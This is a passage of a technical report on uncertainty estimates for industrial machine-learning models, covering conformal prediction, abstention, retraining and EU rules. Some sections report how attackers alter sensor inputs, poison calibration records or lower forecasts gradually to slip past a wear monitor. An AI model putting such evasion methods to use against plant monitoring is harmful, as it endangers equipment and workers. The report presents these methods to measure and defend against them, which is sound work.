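The main test used 300 calibration connections and 300 test connections from each of three public datasets, and was repeated with three random samples. Li randomly altered the sender's features by up to 0.15 or 0.30 on a normalised scale. The target coverage was 95%. Each cell gives the results for the smaller and larger limits.

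| Dataset | Calibrated on clean data | Clean data, weighted | Calibrated on altered data | True class ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 85% / 84% | 90% / 90% | 95% / 95% | 92% / 91% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39% / 36% | 39% / 35% | 95% / 97% | 32% / 30% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9% / 8% | 51% / 51% | 97% / 94% | 15% / 14% |

These losses came from random changes, with no search for the most harmful ones. The weighted results use Tibshirani and colleagues' correction for covariate shift. The correction failed on CIC-IDS-2018, and on RT-IoT2022 its coverage under the larger change ranged from 16% to 73% across samples. Li attributes this to poor overlap between clean and altered traffic, which gives almost all the weight to a few calibration cases.

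Calibrating on altered data restored coverage, but the resulting prediction sets were not always useful. On HIKARI-2021, most sets contained a single class. On CIC-IDS-2018, they contained an average of 4.2 to 4.5 of the five possible classes, so an analyst learned almost nothing from them. The last column of the table shows the reason for this difference. Raising the threshold can add the true class to the set, but if the model ranks several wrong classes above it, the set will include those too.

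Coverage for rare attacks was also poor, despite the higher average. Even after calibration on altered data, coverage for one class was as low as 48%. Using a separate threshold for each class raised the lowest class coverage on that dataset to 98%, but also made the prediction sets larger.

A more capable attacker could break the restored guarantee. Li let the attacker try 20 changes on each CIC-IDS-2018 connection and keep the most harmful one. When the attacker used a separate model to choose, coverage stayed near 95%. When the attacker could query the detector's own scores and knew the true class, coverage fell to about 87% for one language model and to between 76% and 79% for another. Hiding the scores from outsiders is therefore worthwhile, though it would not stop an attacker who can build a close copy of the detector.

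Li's other defence removes every feature the attacker can change and any feature calculated from them. If the attack cannot alter the detector's input, it cannot alter the prediction set, so the original guarantee holds. On RT-IoT2022, none of 180 attack attempts changed the reduced input. When the detector used all the features, the same attack cut coverage to below 1%.

The reduced detectors were 86% to 92% accurate on clean traffic, compared with over 99% for the full ones. The guarantee also depends on choosing the right features. One of the five remaining features was connection duration, which a sender can often influence. The other four describe the replies, which may change with what the sender transmits.

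The study is a single-author preprint. Its datasets describe connections but not the physical values they carry, whereas a detector on a control network could also check whether a reported pressure is plausible. An XGBoost classifier, which combines many decision trees, showed the same pattern of coverage loss and recovery, so the problem is not specific to language models.

### Corrupted calibration data

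The methods above all assume that the calibration data are genuine. An attacker who can edit maintenance logs or laboratory results could change the calibration errors and so affect every later interval without changing the live readings.

The earlier plant has 19 calibration errors and a target coverage of 90%, so the 18th smallest error sets the half-width of its intervals. If an attacker makes two errors enormous, the 18th smallest is one of them, and every interval becomes too wide to use. If the attacker instead replaces the two largest errors with zero, the original 16th smallest error sets the half-width, and coverage falls to 16/20, or 80%.

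Changing $m$ of the $n$ errors can move the threshold by at most $m$ places in the sorted list. Engineers can therefore protect the guarantee by using the $(k+m)$-th smallest error instead of the $k$-th. With 199 errors and a 90% target, protecting against five false records means using the 185th smallest error instead of the 180th, which raises expected coverage on genuine data to 92.5%. With 19 errors, the plant can protect against one false record but not two, because two would require a 20th error, which doesn't exist. This method stops an attacker from making the intervals too narrow, but not from making them too wide.

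*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports more targeted attacks, which change the uncertainty for chosen cases. Scholten and Günnemann propose a defence in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*. They divide the calibration data into separate parts, form a prediction set from each and keep the classes that appear in most sets. A few false records can then affect only a few sets. However, each part needs enough cases, and plants rarely have enough recorded failures to divide.

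Methods that update as labels arrive give an attacker repeated opportunities to distort the intervals. In the earlier example of adaptive conformal inference, with one laboratory sample every eight hours, two days of false results would make the interval infinite. Making the intervals too narrow takes longer, because each apparent hit raises the permitted miss rate by only 0.2 percentage points. An attacker would have to disguise every miss for about 17 days to double that rate from 10% to 20%.

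### Physical limits on an attacker

Results from photographs may overstate the danger to a plant in some respects. An attacker can usually change each pixel of a digital image independently, whereas a plant's sensor readings have to be consistent with one another and with the machine's past readings. An outsider may also be able to reach only a few sensors and have no way to query the model. However, few people could spot a false vibration signal by eye, whereas a person can look at a suspicious photograph.

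Arunkumar and colleagues' monitor uses one physical rule, that wear does not reverse. An engine with 80 cycles left should have about 70 left ten cycles later, so a forecast of 30 or 110 is suspicious. The monitor compares each forecast with the previous 30 forecasts it accepted for the same engine. It sets its tolerance from complete engine histories and needs at least 19 to keep the average share of false reviews below 5%.

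On the simple turbofan subset, an attacker who altered one forecast without triggering the monitor could cause a false alarm in 4.6% of healthy engine cases and could not make any failing engine look safe. With a simpler check that only required forecasts to lie in a fixed range, the attacker could cause false alarms in 52.9% of healthy cases and make 15.1% of failing ones look safe.

An attacker can get around much of this protection by lowering the forecast gradually, because the monitor accepts each small step and compares the next one with the falsified history. This makes false alarms possible in 63.8% of healthy cases. Updating the history only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced this to 48.0%, but an inspection every 50 cycles gave 65.5% because the comparison was then out of date. These figures are upper limits because they assume the attacker can set each forecast to any value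 within reach.

The monitor also helped on data from a real compressor on the Porto metro. With a shorter history of ten forecasts, it reduced possible false alarms from 99.8% to 10.4% of healthy cases, and hidden failures from 50.0% to 18.3% of cases close to failure. But the test data contain only two failures, too few for the guarantee on false reviews to hold. The monitor flagged 7.5% of clean cases, against a target of 5%.

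Redundant sensors provide a different check. If a controller uses the middle reading of three thermometers, an attacker has to falsify two of them to control the result. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) describes a method that identifies and discards false readings even if the attacker fully controls them and targets different sensors at each step. The method can be trained on genuine data alone, but the paper reports finding no suitable measured data to test it on.

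Redundant sensors help only if they do not share a point of attack. A device on a data bus, as in Mode and colleagues' scenario, could falsify all three thermometers at once. Statistical agreement between sensors is not enough either, since the out-of-distribution detector in the turbofan tests checked whether sensor readings formed a normal combination and still missed large errors.

Building physical laws into the forecasting model might make it harder to mislead, but the evidence is weak. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a systematic review, calls the results on robustness inconclusive because studies define the term differently. Its examples cover noise, distribution shift and false alarms, not deliberate attacks. The false-alarm study used a single turbine with one documented fault.

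## Using uncertainty in plant decisions

An uncertainty estimate reduces harm only if it changes what the plant does. Decisions about inspections, repairs and reviews usually depend on how two costs compare.

### From a failure probability to an inspection

If an inspection costs 5,000 and prevents a failure that would cost 200,000, inspecting is cheaper on average whenever the failure probability exceeds

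$$p^* = \frac{5{,}000}{200{,}000} = 2.5\%$$

At a true failure rate of 6%, skipping the inspection costs an expected 0.06 × 200,000 = 12,000, which is 7,000 more than the inspection itself. If the model outputs 1% for such machines, the plant skips the inspection and loses an average of 7,000 on each one. The opposite error costs less here. If the model outputs 6% when the true rate is 1%, the plant spends 5,000 to avoid an expected loss of 2,000, wasting 3,000.

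Because the threshold is far below 50%, a classifier that returns only the more likely label is of little use. It would label a machine with a 20% failure probability as healthy, even though the expected loss is 40,000. Calibration matters most near the threshold. Predicting 30% when the true rate is 60% does not change the decision in this example, because the plant inspects either way. Predicting 1% instead of 6% reverses the decision, yet it would add at most 0.05 to the expected calibration error (ECE), an increase many engineers would accept. Engineers can check for this error directly by counting failures among the machines rated below the threshold. Of 400 machines rated at 1%, about four should fail, and 24 failures would suggest a true rate near 6%.

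The calculation assumes that an inspection always finds the fault in time. If inspections succeed in only 80% of cases, the threshold rises to 5,000/(0.8 × 200,000), or 3.1%.

### Scheduling by the lower end of the interval

The gearbox forecast from the start of the report had a mean of 40 weeks and a standard deviation of 10. If the plant replaces the gearbox at week 40, there is a 50% chance that it fails first. Replacing it at week 24, the lower end of the 90% interval, reduces that chance to about 5%.

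How early to act depends again on costs. If a failure costs 200,000 and each week of unused life costs 1,000, the expected cost of planning the replacement for week $t$ is

$$200{,}000\,P(T<t) + 1{,}000\,\mathbb{E}[\max(T-t,\,0)]$$

where $T$ is the true remaining life. With a bell-shaped distribution, this is about 104,000 at week 40 and 27,000 at week 24. The minimum, just under 25,000, is at about week 20. The lower end of a 90% interval is therefore a reasonable default, but a costlier failure justifies going lower still.

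An engineer who needs a safe date can calibrate only the lower end of a conformal interval, by recording how far the model overestimated each calibration engine's life. With 19 engines, subtracting the 18th smallest overestimate from a new forecast gives a lower limit with 90% coverage, if the engines are exchangeable. A two-sided 90% interval is less suitable because it guarantees only that at most 10% of true values fall outside it on average, and all of those misses could fall below the lower end.

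A cautious maintenance rule can also cost more than it saves. *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration* (Parthasarathy, Kirubakaran and colleagues, 2026) adapts NASA's simulated turbofan data to imitate measuring instruments that drift and need readjusting. One rule readjusts an instrument when the forecast time to unacceptable drift falls below a margin. A cautious rule uses the 10% quantile of the forecast instead. The study sets the cost of a violation, meaning an instrument that drifts too far, at five times that of a readjustment. The last column below shows the ratio above which the cautious rule would be cheaper.

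| Dataset | Readjustments: forecast / 10% quantile | Violations: forecast / 10% quantile | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 743 / 2,386 | 90 / 26 | 26 |
| FD002 | 6,063 / 28,341 | 2,047 / 152 | 12 |
| FD003 | 9,075 / 9,284 | 13 / 11 | 105 |
| FD004 | 3,965 / 18,021 | 2,296 / 823 | 10 |

At a ratio of five, the cautious rule cost more than the other rule on every dataset, and on three of them it also cost more than waiting for each violation and then readjusting. At the ratio of 40 in the inspection example, the cautious rule would have been cheaper than the other rule on every dataset except FD003, where the ordinary forecast already prevented nearly every violation.

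These ratios are rough. The two rules used different networks as well as different quantiles. Periodic readjustment also left exactly as many violations as doing nothing in advance, which suggests that planned readjustments did not reset the drift in the simulation. If so, spending under the cautious rule may have gone repeatedly to instruments that a real readjustment would have fixed.

### When to abstain

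Abstention requires a rule for which cases the model refers to someone else and a plan for who handles them. The rule can use a minimum confidence, a maximum interval width or a limit of one label per prediction set. For a calibrated classifier, the costs of review and error determine the minimum confidence. If an engineer's review costs 300 and always finds the right answer, and a wrong diagnosis costs 3,000, review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 10%, which means confidence is below 90%.

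The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 diagnoses a month, using invented figures.

| Minimum confidence | Cases answered | Errors among them | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 112 | 0 | 336,000 |
| 60% | 920 | 72 | 80 | 240,000 |
| 80% | 800 | 36 | 200 | 168,000 |
| 95% | 600 | 12 | 400 | 156,000 |
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 300,000 |

Each increase in the threshold removes fewer errors per review than the last. The first 80 reviews remove 40 errors, but the 200 between the 80% and 95% thresholds remove only 24. At half an hour per review, the 95% threshold takes 200 hours a month. A plant with 100 hours to spare would have to use the 80% threshold or accept a growing queue. It also needs a default for cases in the queue, such as keeping the existing maintenance date, because a machine keeps wearing while its case awaits review.

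The number of reviews depends on operating conditions as well as the threshold. A change of load can push half the cases below 80% overnight, and an attacker can cause the same drop deliberately. Reviewers may also be less reliable than the calculation assumes. An engineer who always accepts the model's most likely label adds 300 to the cost and removes no errors, so the plant should record how often reviewers change the diagnosis.

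### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is a second model that estimates how likely the original model is to be wrong. It leaves the original unchanged and can use information the original does not use, such as whether a sensor is loosely mounted. The idea builds on Kläs's division of uncertainty into three sources: the model's ordinary error, poor input quality and use outside the application scope.

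*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes the parts of an uncertainty wrapper. A quality model measures factors that affect the input, and a quality impact model links them to the chance of error. A scope model and a scope compliance model estimate the chance that a case lies outside the intended use. According to *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), a decision tree divides the application scope into areas of similar uncertainty, so an engineer can see why a case received a high uncertainty estimate.

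For a gearbox, the tree might split cases by whether the signal is noisy and then by whether the shaft speed is steady. Each final group gets an error rate from held-out cases, with an allowance for chance. If the model made no errors on 59 independent cases in a group, the plant can be 95% sure that the model's error rate in that group is below 5%. If the wrapper gives an 8% chance of error within scope and a 5% chance that the case is out of scope, and the plant counts every out-of-scope answer as wrong, the total chance of error is 1 − 0.92 × 0.95, or 12.6%.

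The tree creates abrupt jumps in estimated uncertainty. A signal just below a noise limit may get 3% and one just above it 12%. The 2022 study addresses this problem. Repeated readings from one machine also need special treatment because they share many of their errors. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends the method to models that combine several measurements from one source.

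Fraunhofer IESE offers the method, and its page *Artificial Intelligence* uses traffic signs, pedestrians and blood cells as examples. A plant would have to identify its own quality factors and collect enough errors under each to fill the tree.

### When a model flags 86.5% of cases

Mubarak, Gebremariam and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme example of abstention in *Dual-branch fusion framework with graph attention networks for compound fault diagnosis*. They trained a classifier on data from a half-size model of a subway train's drivetrain, with three recordings of each of 22 health states. They then ran it on 252 unlabelled samples from operating conditions deliberately left out of the training data.

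The system answered only if its most likely label had a probability of at least 50%. It answered 30 cases (11.9%) and flagged 218 (86.5%) as low-confidence. A separate detector, trained on normal operation, marked the other four as unknown. The researchers call the high rate of low-confidence flags a safety feature. They argue that a missed fault costs far more than an unnecessary inspection, and that a model forced to answer every case would look better but wouldn't show engineers where to intervene.

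That argument is partly right, since confident answers under unfamiliar conditions would be worse. But a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and without labels nobody can tell whether this one did. A program that flagged cases at random could also have flagged 86.5% of them. Even if mechanics checked the 30 answered cases and found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence).

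At half an hour per case, reviewing the 222 unanswered cases would take 111 hours, compared with 126 hours for all 252. The model would save 12% of the review time, but at an unknown risk.

A prediction made with low confidence can still be useful. With 22 possible states, a probability of 40% is almost nine times what an even spread would give, and a short list of likely faults could speed up each review. The system also calculates a risk index, which divided the samples into 71 apparently healthy and 181 apparently faulty. If that division is right, engineers would know which samples to review first. The paper presents the index as identifying the faulty samples, but nobody has checked this prediction either.

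The paper's figures also conflict. It gives the healthy group of about 71 samples a confidence of 0.55 to 0.60, yet only 30 of all 252 samples reached 0.50. The publisher released the paper as an unedited manuscript, so the final version may resolve this.

The high accuracy on labelled data, from 82.4% to 95.1% depending on the fault type, is not conclusive either. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation and described the folds as stratified, which normally means that every state appears in every fold. With only three recordings per state, that is possible only if they split recordings between folds, which leaks information into the test.

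On this evidence, the 86.5% rate is a useful warning that conditions have changed, but the model is not yet usable for diagnosis under those conditions. A plant that saw such a rate should return to its previous maintenance rules and have mechanics inspect a random sample of both answered and flagged machines. If the errors are concentrated among the flagged machines, the safeguard works, and the labels from these inspections can help recalibrate or retrain the model until it answers more cases.

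### Five years of semiconductor materials

A better-documented example comes from Merck. Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, used the company's records of about 1,200 batches of a chemical product for semiconductor manufacturing, made over five years at three or four a week. During that time, a supplier moved production of one raw material to another site, which affected the last 30% of batches.

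A random forest predicted one quality measure from raw material tests and environmental conditions. Before production, the plant can use such a forecast to choose which lots of material to combine, so that quality stays between two control limits, each set three standard deviations from the process mean. The researchers called a forecast poor if its error exceeded half the distance between the limits. With errors that large, even a batch forecast to land midway between the limits would often fall outside them.

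Without retraining, many errors exceeded the whole control range, and some were more than twice that range. Retraining every 100 batches helped only a little. Retraining every five batches, or roughly every ten days, removed about 80% of what the paper calls out-of-range predictions. In a second analysis, the benefit was smaller, with poor predictions falling by 25% to 30% after the supplier change and by 10% to 15% during gradual drift. The paper does not reconcile these figures with the 80%.

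With frequent retraining, it mattered little whether the training data was the latest 100 batches or all earlier ones. With retraining every 100 batches during gradual drift, using only the latest 100 sometimes produced more bad predictions than no retraining, up to 140% of the original number in some categories.

They recommend retraining every five batches without retuning the model settings each time, because retuning lengthened training by 40% to 60%. But retuning also improved the figures for poor predictions by 10 to 20 percentage points, though not consistently. A random forest trains quickly on 100 batches, so a plant where rare, large errors matter most might reasonably accept the extra time.

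With so few batches, the researchers did not want to set any aside for calibration. They used CV+, a conformal method that uses cross-fitting to calculate each batch's error from a model trained without that batch. These errors and the models' forecasts determine the prediction interval for a new batch. This approach saves data but weakens the guarantee. With a 90% target, CV+ guarantees only about 80% coverage, although actual coverage is usually close to the target. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which drift violates.

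In the tests, coverage was above target at most confidence levels. Drift reduced coverage when the model was not retrained. Retraining every five batches brought it back towards 90%, with intervals about half as wide as the control range. At 95% confidence, a model trained on only 50 batches gave intervals wider than the entire control range, and these would be useless for choosing materials.

The point forecast predicted only 1.9% of the batches that ended up outside the limits. Counting a warning whenever the 90% interval crossed a limit caught over 80% of them.

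The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how useful these warnings would be. A rule that flagged every batch would catch 100% of the bad ones. If 50 of 1,000 batches were bad and the intervals flagged 40 of them along with 150 good ones, about one warning in five would be correct. Much of the gain may also come from warning earlier. If every interval is half as wide as the control range, the rule is the same as warning whenever the point forecast is within a quarter of that range from either limit. The conformal method still adds something because it calculates that margin from past errors instead of relying on guesswork.

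A 90% interval caught fewer than 90% of the bad batches because its coverage was lowest near the upper limit, where forecast errors were also larger. When the researchers sorted batches by actual quality into 20 equal groups, coverage exceeded 90% in the middle groups but fell below 90% near the limit. They think the most likely cause is an unrecorded variable. Investigating a bad batch may identify the variable, and the plant can then measure it and add it to the model.

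Gao and colleagues argue that the problem is smaller in practice because the plant chooses materials with forecasts in the centre of the range, where coverage is high. This does not follow from their test, which grouped batches by actual rather than forecast quality. A batch with a central forecast may still turn out near a limit. Choosing the best forecast from many combinations also favours those whose forecasts happen to be too optimistic.

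The proposed display shows each interval beside the control limits, with a thumbs-up if the whole interval fits within them and a warning icon if the forecast is acceptable but much of the interval lies outside. The study does not test whether operators make better decisions with this display, and Mubarak and colleagues did not test their flags on engineers either. A plant could test the display by showing the intervals to some shifts and only the forecasts to others, then comparing the lots they choose and the resulting quality.

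The study covers one product, one quality measure and one type of model, and the data are not public. The researchers tested the model by replaying past records and did not let it influence production. Retraining also suits this product far better than it suits remaining-life forecasts, because every batch soon gets a quality test.

### A monitoring routine

Gao and colleagues suggest tracking coverage over the most recent batches and raising an alarm when it falls below the target. The idea is good, but the alarm limit needs to be lower than the target to allow for chance variation. With a 90% target and 50 independent batches, coverage falls below 90% in 38% of windows even if nothing is wrong. If the alarm instead went off at 80% or lower, meaning at least ten misses, only 2.5% of windows would trigger it by chance. This plant takes about 14 weeks to produce 50 batches, so coverage tracking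 needs to be combined with faster checks.

| Check | Labels needed | What it can reveal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input ranges and combinations | No | Faulty sensors, new materials, extrapolation | Check the sensor, then abstain on affected cases |
| Abstention rate | No | Unfamiliar conditions, a flood of reviews | Find the cause before changing the threshold |
| Residuals | Yes | A changed relation between input and output | Retrain, or suspend the model if errors are large |
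| Coverage for each asset | Yes, many | Intervals that are too narrow for one machine | Recalibrate that machine or group |

Input checks come first because they work immediately. They would probably have caught the supplier change, which separated old and new batches into two clear clusters. They cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs looking normal, so the plant also needs to monitor residuals. A simple starting point is Ashraf and colleagues' rule for the power plant, which looks for three consecutive daily errors above twice the test error.

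Engineers need to measure coverage separately for each asset, because a good average can hide one asset with poor coverage. For a soft sensor with one laboratory sample per shift, collecting 50 labels per reactor takes about 17 days. Where labels are scarcer, engineers can pool data from similar assets, but this may hide poor coverage on one of them.

A model can be retrained on a schedule or after an alarm. Gao and colleagues prefer a schedule because an alarm based on errors comes only after the model has already made bad forecasts, and because thresholds are hard to set with few batches. But if a pump is slowly failing, an anomaly detector that retrains every week will learn to treat the failing pump as normal. Such a model should be retrained only on data from periods that someone has confirmed as healthy.

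Before installing a retrained model, engineers should compare it with the old one on recent labelled cases that neither was trained on. They also need to recalculate the prediction intervals, since the existing ones were calibrated on the old model's errors, and keep the old model in case the new one does worse.

The plant should decide in advance what will replace the model when it is suspended. If the model is a soft sensor in a control loop, the plant might use the latest laboratory value and slower, more cautious control. Fixed maintenance intervals can replace a remaining-life forecast. The fallback must not depend on the same suspect sensor, and operators need to practise using it.

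### Binding rules

No binding EU rule described here requires a specific accuracy, calibration error or coverage for industrial models. The closest is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must also declare the accuracy and how they measured it. The article covers resilience to faults and attacks, including altered inputs and poisoned training data, but does not specifically require calibrated probabilities or prediction intervals.

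These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, including some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products under EU safety legislation. A system in service before its date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), though the position of public authorities is less clear.

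Many of the models in this report may never count as high-risk. Under the European Union's amendment, a safety function must be the system's intended purpose, as its provider defines it. Systems meant only to optimise performance or for quality control unrelated to safety do not qualify, so Gao and colleagues' quality model would probably not count as high-risk. By contrast, a vision system that stops a machine when a person comes too close has a safety function.

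The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the current directive (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*) and reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. If a manufacturer follows the AI Act's harmonised standards, its high-risk system is presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements until machinery standards for AI exist.

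Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises this as a two-year gap, using the example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person. EUROGIP replies, in effect, that the general health and safety requirements for machinery still apply in full. Both points are correct, but moving machinery out of the AI Act does not explain the gap, because the Act's postponed rules for products would also have started on 2 August 2028. The greater risk is that the Commission's requirements arrive late or turn out weaker.

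### Voluntary guidance

Technical guidance is available now, but it creates no legal duty by itself. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, addresses functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It covers both AI used inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. Conventional safety functions suit a model with uncertain accuracy, because a pressure relief valve or a hard-wired shutdown works whether or not the model is right.

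In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the systems that run physical processes. It advises operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and safety measures in place. A plant can follow this advice without waiting for 2028. It can also ask its suppliers to follow it by writing specific tests into purchase contracts, such as minimum coverage on unseen machines.
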